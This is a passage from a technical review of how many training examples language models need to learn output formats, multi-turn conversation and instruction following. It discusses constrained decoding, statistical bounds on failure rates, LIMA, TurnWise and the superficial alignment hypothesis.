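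A high IFBench score doesn't guarantee reliable output in one particular format. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment tasks, includes one task where the model must return its verdict in JSON. MiniMax-M3 produced readable JSON in only 298 of 872 responses (34%), while the other systems did so in 97.8% to 100% of responses. When the researchers searched MiniMax-M3's text directly, they found one clear verdict in every response, and 70% of those verdicts were correct, but the model had lost most of its marks because of formatting.

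A few dozen training examples might fix a problem like this, but a developer who controls how the model generates text may not need any examples to get the syntax right. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes constrained decoding, in which software works out what the format allows before each token and blocks everything else. If a field can only hold "yes" or "no", for instance, the model can't write "probably".

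*The Format Tax* (2026) tested constrained decoding on six open models answering reasoning questions in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Constrained decoding raised the average share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, and from 65.0% to 96.2% for JSON alone. The weakest model, SmolLM3 3B, went from 36.1% to 86.1% without further training.

The share is below 100% even though the software blocks every invalid token, possibly because the software can't force the model to finish. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports that a model under such constraints sometimes produced blank lines until it ran out of tokens. JSON allows blank lines between fields, so the software didn't block them. The team stopped using the constraints.

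Constrained decoding also doesn't improve the answers. In *The Format Tax*, accuracy was 61.5% when models could answer freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software enforced it. Correct answers counted even if their format was wrong, so the loss isn't due to parsing.

Ordinary constrained decoding also can't enforce every rule about the contents. In one task from the BoN Appetit team, the model had to assign probabilities to 11 classes. It returned correct JSON, but only 86.2% of its predictions met all the requirements. The rest often failed because the probabilities didn't add up to exactly 1. A grammar can require 11 numbers between 0 and 1, but it doesn't check their sum. To get correct sums, the developer would need examples, a reward for correct sums, or a line of code that rescales the numbers.

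Constrained decoding therefore takes less work than teaching with examples when the format has a grammar and the only problem is syntax. Examples are still useful when the developer can't control decoding, or when the model puts the wrong content in a field.

The hardest case is JSON whose structure changes with every request. The user supplies a schema, which specifies the fields and what each may contain, and the model has to produce a record that matches it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 40,000 schemas from public sources, averaging almost 36,000 characters each. They kept 3,746 for testing and used the rest for training.

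The SFT data combined tasks built from the training schemas with about 62,000 examples from other datasets. Training on it raised the share of valid outputs from Llama 3.1 8B on complex schemas from 64.3% to 74.6%. About a quarter of the outputs were still invalid after tens of thousands of examples with varying layouts, whereas 20 examples of a single layout brought failures below 5% on the bar exam.

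The schemas are harder, which explains part of the difference. The training data may also have been poor, because Lu and colleagues couldn't find a reliable way to generate correct JSON for complex schemas at scale. They therefore turned to reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a correct response for each prompt. A program scored each of the model's attempts by how much of it was valid. This raised the share of valid outputs to 90.5%.

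Reinforcement learning also did less harm than SFT on other tasks. When the model had to answer competition mathematics questions in JSON, its score fell from 85.6% to 63.8% after SFT, but was 88.0% after reinforcement learning. Training on a large SFT set for one format can evidently make a model worse at the task it performs in that format. The size of the set may have caused the drop, but so may the quality of its responses.

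### Small format sets before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can teach a format only if the model sometimes gets it right, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) gives an example from models trained to answer questions from retrieved documents, using several output templates. A model with 0.5 billion parameters followed one template in 1.03% of its responses without reinforcement learning and 99.50% with it. It followed another template in 0.03% of its responses without reinforcement learning and 0.00% with it.

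The templates also differed in what they required, so the starting rate may not be the whole explanation. But a model that almost never produces a layout could easily fail to learn it. The study's larger models, with 7 billion parameters, began at much higher rates for most templates and reached at least 98.5% on all of them.

Developers can avoid the problem with a cold start, a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning. For R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model on thousands of long worked solutions in a consistent, readable layout with a summary at the end. An earlier version trained without this step reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages.

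*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) reports a similar benefit on card-game and navigation tasks. Without SFT, the base model produced rambling answers that the scorer couldn't use, and reinforcement learning failed. SFT made the output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

DeepSeek's thousands of examples also taught the model how to write out long reasoning, so the format alone might have needed far fewer. The bar exam result suggests that a few dozen could often be enough for a cold start, since the model only has to use the format often enough for reinforcement learning to make it reliable afterwards.

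Some base models don't need a cold start. Pyatkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B a prompt that described the required tags and opened the first one, then went straight to reinforcement learning. After the same kind of training, the base model scored 87.8 on IFEval, close to the post-trained version's 89.1. The base model scored higher on IFBench, 53.7 against 45.9, but it also had more room to reason before answering.

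A response can follow the required format and still contain a wrong answer. The 0.5-billion-parameter model that followed its template in 99.50% of responses got no answers right on any of three datasets. With a simpler template that asked only for the answer, a model of the same size followed the format every time and got between 24% and 37% of answers exactly right. Anyone using reinforcement learning after a cold start should therefore track format and accuracy separately.

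### How many clean outputs are enough

A claim that some number of examples "suffices" usually rests on a test without failures. As the earlier case of 50 clean prompts showed, such a test can hide a failure rate of almost 6%, and a short calculation gives the figure for a test of any size. Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each prompt, independently of the others. The chance that it produces $n$ clean outputs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

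$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when a test has found no failures. It is poor for very small tests, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Clean outputs, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
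|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 872 | 0.34% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

LIMA's published evidence for its six examples consists of two prompts, the sample size in the first row. Even if the team had picked those prompts at random, the model could have failed on three quarters of similar requests. With 100 clean outputs, the true failure rate could still be 3%, or 30 broken records per thousand.

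The 872 outputs in *EHR-Bench* are a much better test. Several models, including GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, returned readable JSON every time, so their failure rates on this task are probably below 0.34%. A million such requests could still produce more than 3,000 failures. Kimi K3 failed twice, so its failure rate is probably below about 0.7%.

The rule assumes that the test prompts are independent and resemble the ones the model will get in use. Sampling ten responses to each of ten prompts gives much less information than sampling one response to each of 100 different prompts, because a model that handles a prompt once will usually handle it again. A change in the prompt can also bring back errors that a test with the original wording would miss, as happened with the model trained on 50 Chinese examples.

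For a fixed format, testing can take more prompts than training. Twenty examples may teach most of the layout, but showing that fewer than one in a thousand outputs fail takes about 3,000 outputs with no format errors. Each test prompt takes less work than a training example, though, because nobody has to write an answer for it and a program can check the output.

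## How many conversations it takes to teach multi-turn behaviour

A program can check thousands of outputs for missing brackets, but judging whether an answer fits the conversation before it usually takes a person or another model. Tests of multi-turn behaviour therefore tend to be small or to rely on model judges. The two experiments most relevant to how many conversations are needed used 30 and 10,000 conversations. Both found an improvement, but they started from different models and measured different things.

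### LIMA's thirty dialogues

LIMA's original 1,000 examples contained no conversations. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested the model in ten live conversations and labelled each response Fail, Pass or Excellent. The model was surprisingly coherent and could refer back to earlier messages, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow a request within three exchanges.

The team then put together 30 dialogues. They wrote ten themselves and adapted 20 from Stack Exchange comment chains, editing them to fit the assistant's style. They went back to the base model, trained it on all 1,030 examples and held ten more conversations based on the same prompts.

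| | 1,000 examples | 1,030 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 19 (45.2%) | 35 (76.1%) |
| Pass | 8 (19.0%) | 10 (21.7%) |
| Fail | 15 (35.7%) | 1 (2.2%) |
| All responses | 42 | 46 |

The failure rate fell from more than one in three to one in 46. In comparisons of whole conversations, the model trained with dialogues did better in seven pairs and tied in three.

In one published pair of conversations, the user asked where the inventor of a time machine would go first, and then asked for the answer as a fictional essay. The model without dialogue training chose the Apollo 11 landing, and its essay mostly repeated its first answer. The model with dialogue training chose ancient Egypt and wrote a story in which the traveller shares a meal with an adviser to the pharaoh. But it proposed a title about ancient astronauts, and when the user objected that the story had none, it agreed and then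 defended the title anyway.

### Turns from the same conversation

If all 88 responses were independent, two models with the same true failure rate would produce a drop in failures this large only about once in 30,000 tries. But responses in a conversation share a topic, a user and everything the model has already written, so a misunderstanding in the second answer can easily spoil the third and fourth. If all 15 failures came from the six conversations that went wrong early, those conversations averaged 2.5 failures each.

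Statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective sample size, which is the number of independent responses that would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses, $m$ is the average number per conversation and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses in the same conversation. LIMA's first test had 42 responses in ten conversations, so $m$ is 4.2. Those 42 responses are equivalent to 42 independent responses if $\rho$ is zero, about 16 if it is 0.5, and ten if it is 1.

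A safer calculation treats each pair of conversations as one observation. Excluding three ties leaves seven pairs, all of which favoured the model trained with dialogues. If the dialogues had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all seven favouring the same model. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. One of the ten conversations with the dialogue-trained model contained a failure, but the true proportion of conversations with failures could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level.

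The conversations were also live, so the user's later messages depended on the model's earlier replies, and the two models didn't receive identical requests. The team held the conversations and graded the answers themselves, so their expectations could have affected both. They also tried only one number of dialogues, 30. This gave a clear improvement over none, but five might have done nearly as well, and 300 might have done better.

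### What single-turn examples already teach

LIMA could converse a little without training on any dialogue examples, and later work found that single-turn training improves answers to follow-up questions. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on training sets ranging from 3 single-turn examples to 4,000. On MT-Bench, the set of 80 two-turn questions, the models' second answers improved as the training set grew. With the largest sets, Mistral's second answers scored almost as well as those of the developer's own post-trained version.

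Putting the single-turn examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters, had the opposite effect. The second answers got worse as the number of examples grew, and eventually became worse than those of the base model with no examples. The team suspects that the model copied the style of the examples too closely, including the way each one stopped after a single answer.

A few conversations in the prompt largely fixed this for Llama. With three single-turn examples, its second answers averaged 5.31 out of 10. Extending each example with a follow-up question and answer raised the score to 6.44. Keeping the single-turn examples and adding three two-turn ones under a separate label gave 6.71, but adding six gave only 6.33. Mistral improved less, from 5.55 to 6.31 at best.

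These results come from prompting, so they don't show that fine-tuning also levels off after three conversations. They do fit LIMA's result that a small number of conversations can change how a model responds to a follow-up. But with a few examples in the prompt, the model still scored considerably lower than Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 7.73.

### Ten thousand synthetic conversations

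Graf and colleagues started from the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B, which could already hold a conversation. On their TurnWise benchmark, a score below 50% means that the judge, GPT-4.1, tends to pick the model's answer to a standalone request over its answer to the same request in a conversation.

TurnWise takes its final requests from AlpacaEval, and each conversation has up to eight user messages. GPT-4 wrote all the earlier assistant answers, so every model continues from the same text and its own earlier mistakes can't affect its final answer. TurnWise also has an absolute score, which compares the model's answer in conversation with GPT-4's answer to the final request alone, and corrects for length.

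To make training conversations, the team took real user prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. For each one, GPT-4.1 wrote several other messages that the same user might have sent. Some were paraphrases of the prompt, as if the user wasn't satisfied with an earlier answer, and others were related questions. If the original prompt asked for a packing list for Iceland, the related questions might be about the weather there and easy hikes. The team combined these messages into a conversation with the original prompt at the end, and GPT-4.1 or Qwen 3 32B wrote the assistant's answers.

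GPT-4.1 wrote each user message from the original prompt alone. This is cheap and keeps the conversation on topic, whereas *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that collected dialogues often drift from the user's original request. But no user message responds to what the assistant wrote, so a stacked conversation can't contain a message like "you didn't really describe the landing", which LIMA's test included.

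The team therefore also tried self-talk, in which a model plays the user and changes an earlier instruction, asks for clarification or follows up on the last answer. They mixed these conversations with stacked ones in some training sets. The table also gives scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows stated constraints, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training | TurnWise, against itself | TurnWise, absolute | IFEval | MMLU |
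|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFT model | 30.1 | 10.0 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| More SFT on 10,000 stacked | 42.9 | 24.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| More SFT on 10,000 mixed | 41.9 | 20.7 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| More SFT on 20,000 mixed | 42.7 | 22.2 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
| Preference tuning, no added conversations | 35.0 | 37.4 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference tuning with 10,000 stacked | 41.2 | 39.1 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| Preference tuning with 10,000 mixed | 40.9 | 38.7 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
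| Preference tuning with 20,000 mixed | 44.2 | 43.4 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

SFT on 10,000 stacked conversations raised the self-comparison score by 12.8 points. The fine-tuned model's answers were still worse in conversation than on standalone requests, but by much less. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 23.9 to 25.1, so the gain doesn't seem to come from the model getting worse at standalone requests, which could also raise the self-comparison score.

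Doubling the mixed data added only 0.8 points in SFT but 3.3 in preference tuning. Each score comes from a single run, so that 0.8-point gain and the one-point advantage of stacked conversations over the mixture could both be noise. The stacked conversations also resemble the benchmark, where a series of related, self-contained questions leads up to the real request. Self-talk might do better on a test in which users correct the assistant.

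### How much of the gain comes from conversation

Graf and colleagues also repeated the training with each of the 10,000 mixed conversations cut to a single user message and its answer. SFT on these shortened conversations raised the self-comparison score from 30.1 to 40.2, and SFT on the full conversations raised it to 41.9, so about 85% of the improvement came without any multi-turn examples.

Conversation makes a larger difference on the absolute score, which rose from 10.0 to 16.9 with the single-turn version and to 20.7 with the full conversations. The single-turn version accounts for almost two thirds of the improvement. Conversations cut to two user messages did as well as the full ones on this score and slightly better on the self-comparison, at 43.5. For this kind of test, the model seems to need some examples of a second turn but to gain little from a seventh or eighth.

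The paper concludes that the benefit goes beyond having more chat data. The absolute scores support this, but most of the SFT gain in self-comparison seems to come from the new answers. The original SFT model may have been weak at open-ended chat, which AlpacaEval tests. Reading the 12.8 points as the effect of teaching conversation would be wrong.

The same experiment suggests that the conversation format is not the main cause of the loss in single-turn performance. SFT on 10,000 stacked conversations cut the IFEval score by 4.6 points and the MMLU score by 5.3, but the single-turn version of the mixed data lowered them by even more on average, to 73.0 and 59.7.

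Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT is more sensitive than preference tuning to the quality of the model that writes the answers, and they recommend preference tuning or a stronger model. Preference tuning did keep both scores close to where they were, but its training data also differed. The team added the conversations to Olmo 3's full preference data, where the smaller sets made up less than 5% of the total, but in the SFT experiments they continued training on the new conversations alone. A model trained only on chat can lose some of its skill at other tasks, so mixing the conversations with the original SFT data might have prevented much of the damage.

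### Why 30 and 10,000 don't conflict

A few dozen dialogues could make an obvious difference to LIMA because its other training examples contained no conversations, whereas Olmo 3 could already answer follow-up questions.

| | LIMA | TurnWise |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base model, LLaMA 65B | Olmo 3 7B after SFT |
| Conversations added | 30, written or edited by people | 10,000 or 20,000, written by models |
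| Standard | Does the answer meet the request? | Is the answer as good as it would be without the conversation? |
| Judge | The research team | GPT-4.1 |

LIMA's test and TurnWise differ most in their standards. A response could pass LIMA's test while being duller or less complete than the same model's answer to the request alone, which TurnWise would count as a loss. LIMA trained with 30 dialogues might well have scored below 50% on TurnWise, and the starting version of Olmo 3 might have failed few requests in ten casual conversations judged by LIMA's standard.

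Graf and colleagues tried no set smaller than 10,000 conversations, so their results don't show that 10,000 is the minimum. If doubling the set to 20,000 improved SFT results only a little, the gains may have levelled off at 1,000 or earlier. The evidence is consistent with a few dozen good dialogues teaching a base model the basics of conversation. It doesn't show how many are needed to make an existing assistant's answers in conversation as good as its single-turn answers, and no SFT set in the TurnWise experiments did this.

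### Requests that arrive in pieces

A model can do well on TurnWise while ignoring the earlier messages. People often start with a vague request and add the details later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting 600 complete requests into pieces. In one, a child is making snowballs for a fight with his sister, and the simulated user reveals the problem over five messages:

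- How long before Jay is ready for the fight?
- He's preparing for a fight with his sister.
- He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
- He needs 60.
- Two melt every 15 minutes.

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers after the fourth message will probably give three hours. It has to drop that answer when the melting comes up.

The requests covered six kinds of task, including maths, Python code, database queries and summaries of long documents. The team ran each request ten times on 15 models, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance was 39% lower on average when the request arrived in pieces. When the team put the same pieces in a single message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The scoring was generous because it counted a correct answer at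 any point in the conversation, which allowed a model several attempts.

Performance fell mostly because the models became less reliable. For each request, the team compared a model's best runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its worst (the 10th). In conversation, the best runs scored only 16% lower, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points, so the same model could solve a problem in one conversation and fail in the next. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, still left a gap of around 30 points.

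In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the problem appeared as soon as the request was split in two, and splitting it further made little difference. Reasoning models did no better. Their answers were 33% longer on average, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

The likely cause is that models answer too early, guess the missing details, and then rely on those guesses. GPT-4o's results on four of the tasks support this explanation. It scored 59.1 when the information arrived in pieces, 76.6 when the user also restated everything in a last message, and 90.9 when it got the same list at the start of a new conversation. In the last two cases a single message contained all the information, so the 14-point difference between them probably came from the earlier exchanges. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*,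 put more weight on a failure to work out what the user means, but they agree that the models have the underlying capability.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models answered questions using retrieved documents. The best of them, 5.6 Luna, lost 5.4 points on average when the question came in pieces. The losses were significant in 28 of 35 combinations of dataset and retrieval method. This average drop is much smaller than those of 2025, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

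### Training a model to wait

Telling a model to wait for missing information doesn't reliably help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) instructed five open models not to answer until the user had supplied every necessary value. On maths problems given in pieces, Phi-4's score rose from 61.2 to 67.9, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 44.7 to 31.3.

They then tried training the model on SFT conversations in which the assistant waits for the last piece of information before answering. In later turns, it may ask for a specific detail. GPT-4o mini wrote the holding replies in many different wordings so that the model being trained wouldn't just memorise a phrase. The final answers were that model's own correct solutions to the complete problem.

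Self-distillation followed SFT, using two copies of the model. A frozen copy receives the whole problem in one message, while the copy being trained receives it in pieces and writes its own replies along the way. Both copies then assign probabilities to each token of the same final answer, and training moves the trained copy's probabilities towards the frozen copy's. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

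| Version | Score on problems in pieces |
|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7 |
| SFT only | 55.6 |
| SFT, then self-distillation with prewritten holding replies | 60.0 |
| SFT, then self-distillation with the model's own replies | 71.7 |

The original model scored 71.5 when it got all the pieces in one message. SFT alone therefore closed about 41% of the gap:

$$\frac{55.6 - 44.7}{71.5 - 44.7} \approx 0.41$$

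The full method closed the whole gap. The difference between the last two rows suggests that SFT falls short because it trains the model on conversations containing replies someone else wrote, while in use the model has to continue from its own replies, including the bad ones. More conversations of the same kind wouldn't necessarily solve that.

The four larger models' single-turn scores on complete problems changed little, by at most 4.4 points. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, lost 7.6 points when it received the pieces as a list. The main test had only 103 problems and a cooperative simulated user. When the user gave false values and corrected them later, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5, compared with 71.0, but that check used only 20 problems.

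In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to train Qwen3 8B on 6,000 maths conversations. The model's score on problems given in pieces rose from 65.9 to 82.5, while its score on complete problems stayed at 90.2. It also improved on five other kinds of task without training on them, and the method did better than SFT on the same conversations.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to wait, but rewarding only correct answers encourages it to guess at every turn. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) withheld part of the problem in some conversations and rewarded the model for declining to answer in those conversations. They began with complete problems and gradually split them into more pieces. The model's score on Laban and Hayashi's benchmark rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and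 it declined to answer unsolvable problems 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%.

Once a model has learned to wait, it may need few examples to do so in a new task. Chen and colleagues gave their maths-trained models a little more SFT on 45 to 67 conversations about writing commands for other software, training only on the final answers. When such requests arrived in pieces, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.9, compared with 45.0 for the original model. Phi-4 went from 29.9 to 89.0, well above the 67.3 that the original scored with all the pieces in one message. The original Phi-4 often broke the strict format for commands, and the new examples fixed that too. These models had already been through the maths training, so the result doesn't show that 67 conversations could teach a model without that training to wait.

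## Why so few examples can be enough

Zhou and colleagues think that LIMA's base model had already learned to converse in pretraining, and that 30 dialogues were enough to bring out that ability. They give the same explanation for the six format examples.

Researchers have supported this superficial alignment hypothesis by showing that a few examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal, that a prompt can produce much of the same change without training, and that changing very few parameters can have a large effect. Critics mostly accept these results but dispute how much we can infer from them about fine-tuning in general.

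### Training without the questions

If fine-tuning teaches a model to match answers to questions, it should fail when the questions are removed from the training set. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing every prompt in LIMA's public dataset with an empty string and training two base models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, on the answers alone.

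They then compared each model with the same base model trained on both questions and answers, using AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate, where 50% would mean equal quality. Llama 2 scored 43.3% when trained on answers alone and 2.4% without this training. The answers might have revealed the questions by restating them, but fewer than 10% of LIMA's answers begin with a restatement. Removing most of the restatements barely changed OLMo's result.

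A further test measured how often a model gives a question's own answer a higher probability than an answer to some other question. Base Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time, and Llama 2 trained on LIMA did so 77.4%. The base model could already match answers to questions, but it probably gave even higher probabilities to text that wasn't an answer. Training on answers makes answer-like text more likely, so the model can then use its matching ability.

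Even training on a single narrow task made the models answer general questions. The table shows win rates against the same base model trained on LIMA.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers only | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
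| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When the team asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems explained it in prose, but the model trained on chess replied with a chess game, as it did to almost every prompt.

The mathematics model used its training layout on questions that closely resembled the training problems. On most other questions, it wrote ordinary prose but still ended with four hash signs and a number. A format learned from narrow data can therefore appear in unrelated answers, and it can also be missing when a prompt differs from the training data.

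Hewitt and colleagues also got base Llama 2 to answer questions without further training, by adjusting its token probabilities with three rules they wrote and tuned by hand. One rule makes ending the response more likely as it gets longer, another penalises repeated tokens, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 words. With all three rules, the model won only 24.4% of its comparisons. Removing the rule about endings lowered the win rate the most, to 10.4%, so a large part of the difference between a base model and an assistant may be when they end their responses.

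### What a prompt can do

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked at which tokens alignment changes. They had a post-trained model write a response. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the post-trained model's next token.

Across 1,000 prompts, Llama 2's chat version chose the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and one of its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the words that begin a list or a refusal. Tokens that carried the facts of an answer usually matched. The two models differed more at the start of a response than later.

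These percentages make the change look smaller than it is. In a response of 200 tokens, the base model would prefer a different token about 45 times. The base model was also continuing the post-trained model's text, so it never had to recover from a bad start of its own. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to a weak chess program that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves, though the other 5% may be the hard ones to find.

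Lin and colleagues then used a prompt to supply the missing style. Their method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens of text before the user's question, made up of general instructions and three example questions with answers. Each answer addresses the question, lists numbered points where suitable and ends with a short summary. One example question asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer is a refusal that suggests better ways to handle the theft.

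OpenAI models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including clarity and engagement. Mistral 7B with this prompt averaged 4.63, ahead of the developer's fine-tuned version at 4.44. Llama 2 70B also beat its chat version, 4.74 to 4.67, but the weaker Llama 2 7B scored below its chat version, 4.33 to 4.47. Because good style strongly raises the scores that model judges give, these averages probably reflect presentation more than correctness.

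URIAL did worse on MT-Bench, the set of two-turn questions, when Zhao and colleagues tested it in 2024:

| Model | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B with URIAL | 7.71 | 5.09 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 base model with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4, post-trained | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The first-turn answers were respectable, but the second-turn answers were far behind, even with GPT-4's base model. Lin and colleagues had said that URIAL could handle conversations, but their evidence was a case study.

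Part of URIAL's success came from its generation settings. With no examples, base Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first answers when it always chose the most likely token and the software penalised repetition. Adding the URIAL prompt raised the score only to 7.00.

Zhao and colleagues also removed the questions from the prompt, as Hewitt's team had done in training. With three examples, Mistral scored 6.94 when given only the answers and 6.99 when given both questions and answers. With six examples, the scores were 7.02 and 7.43. Pairing the three answers with the wrong questions lowered the score to 5.04. The style of the answers seems to account for most of the benefit from the first few examples, while the match between question and answer starts to matter as more are added.

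Prompting can need far fewer examples than fine-tuning to convey a style. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the first answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave with 20 to 30 examples in the prompt. For Mistral, the two methods did about equally well with up to 50 examples.

### Changing very few parameters

Developers often fine-tune a model by freezing its original parameters and training an adapter, a set of extra weights that is usually less than 1% of the model's size. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted Qwen2.5 7B by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%.

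SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The team attributes this to SFT making the model fit every token of an example, including incidental wording, whereas a reward depends only on whether an answer was right. Each reward therefore carries at most one bit. The reinforcement learning run made three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, so its rewards carried at most 90,000 bits in total, or about 11 kB.

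The starting model was already post-trained, and the task was mathematics, so the result doesn't show that training 13 parameters could turn a base model into an assistant. Some of the gain may have come from format, since the starting score of 76% could partly reflect correct answers in a form that the scorer didn't accept. In another of the paper's comparisons, which takes its baseline from an earlier study, the same model scores 88.2% on these problems before this training, and training 13 parameters adds only 3.6 points.

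### Measuring adaptation in bits

Examples, prompts and parameters are hard to compare directly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) treats each as a computer program so that all three can be compared by length.

A task $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score on the task is the average score of its outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target:

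$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would probably be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and calculate. It could be much shorter if it had free access to the weights $\theta$ of a language model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

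Here $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model, and only the program's own length counts. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that short programs can perform many complex tasks when they can use a pretrained model.

Fine-tuning fits this definition because a program can contain a compressed training set, decompress it, train the model on the examples and then answer the test questions. The team chose arithmetic coding, a compression method that uses the model's own predictions, so a token with probability $p$ under the model takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. In the earlier France example, "Paris", the full stop and the end marker had probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, so they take 1, 0.3 and 3.3 bits, or 4.6 in total. An example that already has a high probability under the model therefore adds little to the program's length.

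The program decompresses one batch, trains on it and uses the updated model to decompress the next. A second pass through the data adds almost nothing to the length, because the program can keep the examples it has already decompressed.

This gives a rough size for LIMA's training set. If its 750,000 tokens cost 2 bits each on average, the total is

$$750{,}000 \times 2 = 1{,}500{,}000 \text{ bits} \approx 190 \text{ kB}$$

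The figure of 2 bits per token is an assumption, equivalent to a perplexity of 4. One bit per token would give 94 kB and three would give 281 kB. At 16 bits per parameter, LLaMA 65B is 130 GB, almost 700,000 times the estimate of 190 kB. That 190 kB is probably too high as a measure of what LIMA learned about style, since many of the bits encode facts in wikiHow articles and Stack Exchange answers.

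### Program lengths for instruction following

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured three open models, SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo 3, after the first stage of pretraining. Some of the programs were very short, including one of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) that raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics. Without adaptation, none of the three models scored above 29.6%.

On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows stated constraints, performance peaked with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 MB. For Olmo 3 7B, a program of 25 million bits, about 3.1 MB, was enough to score 68.5%. The same network with random weights never got above 26.6%, and it probably scored that much because even nonsense text can meet constraints such as avoiding commas or using only lower case.

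Post-trained versions of SmolLM3 3B and Olmo 3 7B gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kB. The base models' performance peaked at about a thousand times that length. But both models' post-training had included exercises like those in IFEval, so the short programs may only have had to elicit a skill the models already had. The result therefore doesn't show that post-training lets a model learn every new constraint from such a short program.

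All these lengths are upper bounds, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general. A much shorter program might exist for the base models, in which case post-training shortened the programs by less than the comparison suggests. The team also couldn't estimate how long a program would need to be without a model, so it tested only half of the hypothesis.

Program length also excludes the data used to find the program. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, those of medium length contained compressed training sets, and the longest and highest-scoring ones contained adapters. The team trained its adapters on all the available data, which for IFEval was 37,000 examples. To make these examples, the team had a reasoning model write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts and kept the correct ones. The IFEval peak therefore shows that a small change to the model is enough, but the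 team used 37,000 examples to find that change.

### The dispute over the hypothesis

Raghavendra and colleagues take the hypothesis to mean, in part, that a few examples can saturate performance on a task. They call it "at best, an over-simplification" because accuracy kept rising after format errors had levelled off.

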